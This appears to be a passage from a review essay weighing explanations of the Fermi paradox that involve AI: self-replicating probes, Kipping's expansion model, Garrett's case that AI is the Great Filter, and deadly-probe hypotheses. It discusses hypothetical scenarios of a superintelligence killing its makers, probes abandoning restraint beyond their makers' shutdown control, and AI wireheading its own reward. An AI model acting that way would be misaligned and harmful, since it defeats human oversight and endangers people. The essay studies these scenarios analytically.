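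For this Ivliev offers the condition *pV* > *c*. Here *p* is the probability per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilisation confined to one place, *V* is the value it sets on its own survival and on preserving its knowledge and biological heritage, and *c* is the cost of the probes as a fraction of its energy budget. Since *c* is tiny, he concludes that almost any risk and any concern for the future are enough to justify some backups. (*V* has to be in the same units as *c* for the comparison to mean anything.)

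The condition leaves out the chance that the backups work and the chance that they cause a disaster. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent and backups would save the civilisation half the time. Their expected benefit is then 0.005*V*. If sending them also creates a 0.6 per cent risk of destruction, perhaps through runaway copies or colonies that become rivals, the expected loss is 0.006*V*, and a cautious AI should refuse to send them, however few resources they take to build. To reduce this danger, Ivliev proposes limiting replication and keeping the power to shut down each probe. This may be enough to persuade some civilisations, and his argument requires only some of them to send backups.

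A larger problem is that wanting backups doesn't explain why a civilisation would fill the Galaxy. If ten sites fail independently, each with a one in ten chance per billion years, the chance of losing all ten within a billion years is one in ten billion. Few civilisations would need a millionth site for insurance, so *pV* > *c* explains why somebody would settle a few nearby systems, but not why anyone should have come here. Curiosity is a better motive for coming here. Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen for more than two billion years, so an AI looking for living planets to study would have had good reason to choose this one.

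### Does quiet expansion need everyone to be quiet?

Ivliev expects expansion to be hard to see because the probes would be small, spend most of their time dormant, signal rarely, avoid disturbing living worlds and replicate only within limits. He still explains the empty Solar System by rarity: he thinks no old, stable civilisation past the threshold arose close enough to reach us. He rejects hidden probes as a general solution because it would require every old civilisation to remain undetectable.

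Quietness therefore does not help explain why nobody is here. It matters when he uses it to explain why no galaxy has been found glowing with waste heat, even though machine civilisations may exist elsewhere. If there are few such civilisations, their rarity also explains that failure. If there are many, every one of them has to prefer small, cool, discreet machinery. His own reply to Popov then applies, because values differ and a small minority is enough to break the pattern. His hypothesis avoids the monocultural fallacy only if quiet civilisations are already rare.

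The same problem can arise within a single expanding civilisation. Ivliev's estimate allows for up to a billion probes, and an order to shut one down could take tens of thousands of years to arrive. Over millions of years these probes begin to look like many independent actors. If there were a million probes, each with a one in a million chance of ever abandoning restraint, the chance that at least one did so would be 63 per cent.

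Evidence from the Solar System cannot yet show whether such civilisations are rare or discreet. Ivliev treats the lack of artefacts as informative, but he grants that a small inactive one could be very hard to detect. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* (2026) notes that much of the Solar System has yet to be searched, and suggests searching images of the lunar surface with AI models that have already identified human-made debris there. Artefact searches of the kind Crawford recommends would test Ivliev's account better than further searches for waste heat.

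### What one expanding civilisation would do to other galaxies

If probes can cross the Galaxy in a small fraction of its age, some could go on to other galaxies. Kipping calculates how rare the launch of an aggressive, self-propagating technology must have been if it has not already overrun most of the Universe. In the model, each galaxy has the same small chance per billion years, λ, of launching an expansion, which then spreads in all directions at a fixed speed *u*. Once the expansion reaches a galaxy, that galaxy stops producing observers like us.

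The fraction of galaxies overrun is 1 − e^(−*X*), where *X* is the expected number of expansions to have started in a given galaxy or reached it from elsewhere. In a universe that did not itself expand, with *n* galaxies per unit volume, *X* after a time *T* would be

*X* = λ*T* + (π/3)*n*λ*u*³*T*⁴.

The first term counts launches at home and the second counts arrivals. The fourth power appears because the volume within reach grows as the cube of time, and launches also accumulate over time. Cosmic expansion slows the fronts' progress between galaxies, so Kipping solves the realistic case numerically.

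If civilisations could start expanding 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, launches from about one galaxy in a million would have filled half the Universe by now. If they could start only at 7.3 billion years, it would take launches from one galaxy in 240,000. With the earlier start and a speed near that of light, one in a billion would be enough. Filling 99.9 per cent of the Universe takes only ten times as many launches as filling half. A single expansion that began at the earlier date and spread at a tenth of the speed of light would have reached about three million galaxies by now.

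This makes explanations based on motive much harder to sustain. If every galaxy had produced one civilisation capable of such a launch, and most of the Universe is still open, fewer than about one in a million of those civilisations can have launched. With a thousand capable civilisations per galaxy, it would have to be fewer than one in a billion. Smart's law of development and the rationality of Popov's AIs would have to hold that reliably. Ivliev's quiet probes would escape the limit as long as they left living planets alone, but any fleet that stopped doing so might not.

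One objection to the premise that most of the Universe is still open is that observers like us can arise only where no front has arrived, so we would find ourselves in an untouched region even if 99.9 per cent of galaxies had been overrun. Kipping agrees that our existence alone tells us little if we reason as though we were a random sample of the observers who actually exist. He can infer more with the self-indication assumption, a rival rule that gives more weight to hypotheses with more observers. If observers arise at a rate proportional to λ, their number is greatest when about 63 per cent of the Universe is full, because a lower rate produces few civilisations and a higher one leaves them little room.

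Popov and Smart deny the assumption behind that last step. They think civilisations may be common and launches absent. In that case λ could be zero however many observers there were, and the self-indication assumption would favour such a Universe over Kipping's half-full one. Telescope surveys provide better evidence against a mostly full Universe. Light from a region overrun at a tenth of light speed would reach us long before the front did, and surveys have found no galaxy obviously altered by machines. But Kipping assumes nothing about what an overrun galaxy looks like, so this evidence counts only against expansions that change a galaxy enough for us to see.

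## Could AI be the Great Filter?

AI might also explain the silence by destroying civilisations before they spread, which would make it all or most of the Great Filter. In his 2009 review, Ćirković listed the misuse of AI alongside biotechnology, nanotechnology and geoengineering as newer means of self-destruction, and raised the same objection to them as to nuclear war. *The Great Silence* puts such cases under "Self-Destruction, Advanced Version", in which civilisations destroy themselves soon after discovering some post-nuclear technology.

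### Garrett's race between AI and spaceflight

The radio astronomer Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, assumes that civilisations arise elsewhere in the Milky Way and that each develops AI early in its technical history. Garrett argues that AI becomes dangerous even before it surpasses its makers, because rival groups will use it in weapons, and decisions made at machine speed could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war. A later superintelligence would no longer depend on its makers and might regard the energy and space they use as waste. It could kill them, for example with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging with machines would save them, since an AI would gain little from a body that is slow, fragile and hard to maintain.

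A civilisation with self-sufficient settlements on several worlds could lose one and learn from the failure. But Garrett expects AI to arrive before such settlements. AI is mainly a problem of computation and can speed up its own development, whereas spaceflight is limited by energy, materials and the harshness of space. Superintelligence may be only decades away, while a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades or centuries. If other civilisations face the same gap, each develops AI while all its members still live on one planet. Garrett therefore estimates that a technical civilisation lasts 100 to 200 years.

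Garrett puts this lifetime, *L*, into the Drake equation, which estimates *N*, the number of civilisations broadcasting in the Galaxy at any time. The equation multiplies the rate of star formation by factors for planets, habitable conditions, life, intelligence and technology, and then by *L*. He takes the astronomical factors to multiply to about 0.1 per year, and those for life, intelligence and technology to multiply to another 0.1. One new civilisation then arises every century, so *N* = 0.01*L*. With *L* between 100 and 200 years, the Galaxy contains one or two civilisations at a time. Radio telescopes sensitive enough to detect them see only a small part of the sky at once, so it is unsurprising that nobody has found them.

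### A hundred million chances

Garrett's formula counts the civilisations that are broadcasting now, but Fermi's paradox also concerns those that started long ago. As an illustration, his rate of one civilisation per century would produce 10⁸ of them over ten billion years. If AI destroyed 99 per cent, a million would survive. The expected number of survivors would be less than one only if the chance of survival were below one in 10⁸. Allowing five billion years for the first civilisations to evolve only halves the total. Even if crossing the Galaxy takes a hundred million years, only about a million civilisations would have started too late to reach us.

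A few survivors would also change Garrett's estimate of one or two civilisations, because the Drake equation uses the average lifetime, which a few very long lives can dominate. If one civilisation in a million broadcasts for a billion years and the rest die after 200, the average rises from 200 years to about 1,200. The equation then gives 12 civilisations instead of two, and ten of the 12 are long-lived survivors. Garrett describes 100 to 200 years as the typical lifetime, but using that figure as the average assumes that practically no civilisation survives longer.

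He acknowledges that 0.1 is highly optimistic for life, intelligence and technology together, and that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If the right value were 10⁻⁹, we would expect only about one civilisation in the Galaxy's whole history. That would explain the silence with almost no need to invoke AI.

Garrett has since proposed a different explanation. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, keeps the factor of 0.01 but replaces a civilisation's lifetime with the period during which we could detect it. Technology grows exponentially at a rate α in this model. We can detect a civilisation only after its technology passes a level *K*min, where its signals become strong enough, and before it passes *K*max, where it switches to methods that our instruments cannot pick up. The time between the two is

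τ = (1/α) ln(*K*max/*K*min).

If technology improves a millionfold between these levels, the logarithm is about 14. A civilisation whose technology doubles every 25 years is then detectable for about 500 years, and one whose technology doubles every five years for about 100. If AI cuts the doubling time to a year, that falls to about 20 years.

On this view, the silence need not indicate "rarity or self-destruction", because civilisations may be abundant and long-lived but use technology that we cannot detect. The same equation, with the same value of a hundred years, therefore fits a Galaxy where AI either kills everyone or makes everyone flourish, so radio silence alone is very weak evidence that AI is deadly.

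The newer explanation also has a problem with exceptions. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, grants that automatic beacons and megastructures might outlast the brief window, and recommends searching for waste heat, which reveals large-scale energy use whatever the technology. He also allows that some civilisations may deliberately stop advancing. A short window helps explain why we receive no radio signals, but not why none of these long-lived civilisations has come here.

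### What happens to the machines?

Nuclear war might leave nobody able to travel, but an AI that kills its makers could travel in their place. Robin Hanson wrote in a parenthesis that the disaster in our future "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". The LessWrong post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for unfriendly AI) quotes his remark and develops it into an argument. An AI that takes over from its makers and spreads is the expanding, lasting life that the filter is supposed to prevent. If many civilisations had ended this way, we should see their AIs spreading across the universe, or the AIs should already have wiped us out.

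People who fear AI can accept this argument. One commenter under the post says the standard belief at the Singularity Institute, an organisation focused on the dangers of AI, is that unfriendly AI makes the puzzle of the filter worse.

Garrett writes that a postbiological civilisation would be especially well adapted to space exploration. His explanation therefore requires the AI to be destroyed too, and he mentions calamities that would end both kinds of civilisation. A nuclear war started by AI weapons might end both, if it came while the AI still depended on its makers. The engineered virus he gives as an example would not, because it would leave a superintelligence in control of an undamaged planet.

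The machines would also have to die out early, before any self-replicating probes were built. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that a filter that comes after such probes is irrelevant to the paradox, since the probes can carry on without their makers. Ivliev similarly places the decisive filter before a civilisation's industry can sustain itself in space.

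Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that the main filter is depopulation. Intelligent species learn to control reproduction, find other things to do than raise children, and slowly die out. If humanity settled at 1.35 children per woman, Dougan's model would leave about 10,000 people by the year 3000. Machines would do more and more of the work, but Dougan expects them to remain unconscious tools and to stop operating once their makers are gone. As evidence, Dougan argues that we would otherwise see machines colonising the universe.

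Using this evidence to explain why we see no such machines is circular. Consciousness is also unlikely to matter. A probe needs instructions for finding material and building copies, but it could follow them without being conscious. If it can repair itself, it need not stop when its owners die. Explanations based on depopulation also face the usual problem of exceptions, because a single community that kept having larger families could eventually repopulate its planet.

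Another reply is that an AI might have goals it can satisfy at home. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests wireheading, in which an AI stimulates its own reward signal instead of doing anything in the outside world. Some AIs might well end up like this, but as with Popov's rational machines, a few exceptions would be enough to break the silence.

A further reply is that AIs expand too fast for us to see them coming. A probe travelling 100,000 light years at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light would arrive only 100 years after the light from its launch. Young civilisations would see an empty sky until just before it arrived, and none would exist in the regions it had already taken over. High speed is a good explanation of why we see no AI approaching, but it doesn't explain well why none has already arrived. Other commenters answer that the Galaxy contains many planets billions of years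 older than ours. If fast AIs were common, they would have filled it long ago, and most civilisations that saw empty skies would have lived much earlier than we do.

### Is losing control of AI a single cause?

Ćirković's objection to self-destruction as an explanation of Fermi's paradox assumes that disasters on different planets are independent. But if it is difficult to control something more intelligent than oneself, it is presumably difficult on every planet. Losing control of AI could then be an attractor, a state that civilisations tend to end up in, as Ćirković suggested totalitarianism might be. Unlike totalitarianism, it would leave no chance of a later escape.

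Whether this amounts to a single cause depends on whether controlling a superintelligence is impossible or only difficult. If it is impossible, and every civilisation builds one and perishes along with it, a single fact explains why they are all silent. But if control is so difficult that only one civilisation in a thousand achieves it, 100,000 would still succeed at Garrett's rate.

Even if a superintelligence can't be controlled, a civilisation might survive by never building one or by settling other planets first. Garrett notes that AI will probably be a key tool for the breakthroughs that settlement requires, so faster progress in AI could also speed up progress in spaceflight. Some species would presumably need less time to spread, such as those with a second habitable planet nearby or weaker gravity to overcome, and so would have a better chance of doing it in time.

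The explanation is also in tension with itself. The makers die because they cannot control what their AI does, yet the explanation accounts for the silence only if every AI stays at home or destroys itself. The less influence the makers have, the harder it is to see why all their AIs would do the same thing.

A commenter on LessWrong avoids this problem by imagining an experiment that every technological civilisation performs while exploring physics and that unexpectedly wrecks its planet. The same law of nature would cause the disaster everywhere, and no machines would survive to expand. AI could be a filter of this kind only if losing control of it reliably destroyed the AI as well as the civilisation.

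### Destructive probes

AI-run machines could destroy other civilisations as well as their makers. In the Deadly Probes hypothesis, one early civilisation releases self-replicating probes that attack any other civilisations they find. In his review, Ćirković considers both probes that malevolent makers designed as weapons and peaceful probes that turned destructive through a copying error and passed it on to their descendants. The probes might home in on radio signals or sweep the whole Galaxy. Only one launch has to go wrong, so the hypothesis satisfies non-exclusivity. David Brin concluded in 1983 that it was one of only two hypotheses that fully agree with both non-exclusivity and observation.

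Our survival is some evidence against probes that attack at the first sign of radio. Powerful radio transmitters have been revealing our presence since about 1930. A probe that detected them and came here at a tenth of the speed of light could have arrived by now only if it started within about nine light years. We can therefore rule out a dense network of such probes, but not a sparse one.

A sparse network, however, might be too slow to keep the Galaxy silent. If the nearest probe were 1,000 light years away, our signals would take 1,000 years to reach it and the probe would take 10,000 years to reach us. By then we might have launched many probes of our own. The makers could avoid this delay by stationing a probe in every planetary system to wait for something more threatening than radio. One LessWrong commenter imagines such outposts buried deep in the crust of every planet, including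 ours. Both this scenario and the zoo with a single founder are consistent with what we see, but we have no evidence for either.

The probes would also have to remain effective for billions of years. The same copying errors that might turn peaceful probes dangerous could presumably also disable dangerous ones. Ćirković acknowledges that malfunctions could leave pockets of old inhabited planets untouched. He prefers the phase-transition hypothesis, partly because we have some understanding of how natural catastrophes could regulate life across the Galaxy.

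Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, proposes a version without hostile intent. The first civilisation to achieve interstellar travel destroys all the others without noticing, much as a construction crew demolishes an anthill. A single rogue AI could do this by filling a supercluster of galaxies with copies of itself and turning every planetary system into a supercomputer. Since nobody has done this to us, Berezin concludes that we are the first and will probably destroy the rest. He argues that our being first needs no further explanation, because any later civilisation would not have had the chance to ask the question.

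But if we are the first, the destruction has not started and cannot explain the Galaxy's silence. At Garrett's rate, the first civilisation would probably have appeared billions of years ago, and another 100,000 would have arisen during the ten million years it might take to cross the Galaxy. For a civilisation as late as ours to be the first, civilisations must be extremely rare. The Galaxy would then be silent whether or not expanding civilisations destroy others.

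### What the silence implies about our own risk

Ćirković argues that whatever explains the silence also has implications for our future, because Copernicanism implies that what has happened to older civilisations is, on average, what will happen to us. He suggests that this is why some researchers, including Hanson, hope that Earth is the only planet in the Galaxy with intelligent life. According to Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), even a filter in our past could be bad news, because it would give us reason to raise our estimate of the risk from recurring natural catastrophes such as gamma-ray bursts.

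If AI were the whole explanation, Garrett's figures would give us less than one chance in 10⁸ of surviving it. But the LessWrong post argues that belief in a filter ahead of us should reduce our fear of an expanding AI, because civilisations that the filter stops cannot be producing such AIs. Conversely, anyone confident that expanding AI is the main danger should think most of the filter is behind us.

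Miller concludes from this, in *When two existential risks are better than one*, that if at most one of the two dangers is real, convincing evidence for both may be better news than convincing evidence for one. Suppose we initially give each danger a 20 per cent chance of being real, leaving a 60 per cent chance that we are safe. Suppose also that our methods have a 90 per cent chance of being reliable and identifying only real dangers, and that otherwise they flag each danger at random, half the time. If they flag only one danger, our chance of being safe falls to about 7 per cent. If they flag both, we know that the methods are unreliable, and the chance returns to 60 per cent.

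None of this shows that AI is safe. At Garrett's rate, a hundred million civilisations would survive if AI destroyed none, and ten million would survive if it destroyed 90 per cent. Both numbers are far too large to fit the silence, so the silence is hardly any evidence that AI is harmless rather than 90 per cent lethal. If civilisations are rare, we can infer even less. The LessWrong post gives the example of a planet with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing intelligent life, whose inhabitants then have one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. They would see an empty sky even though AI would probably kill them.
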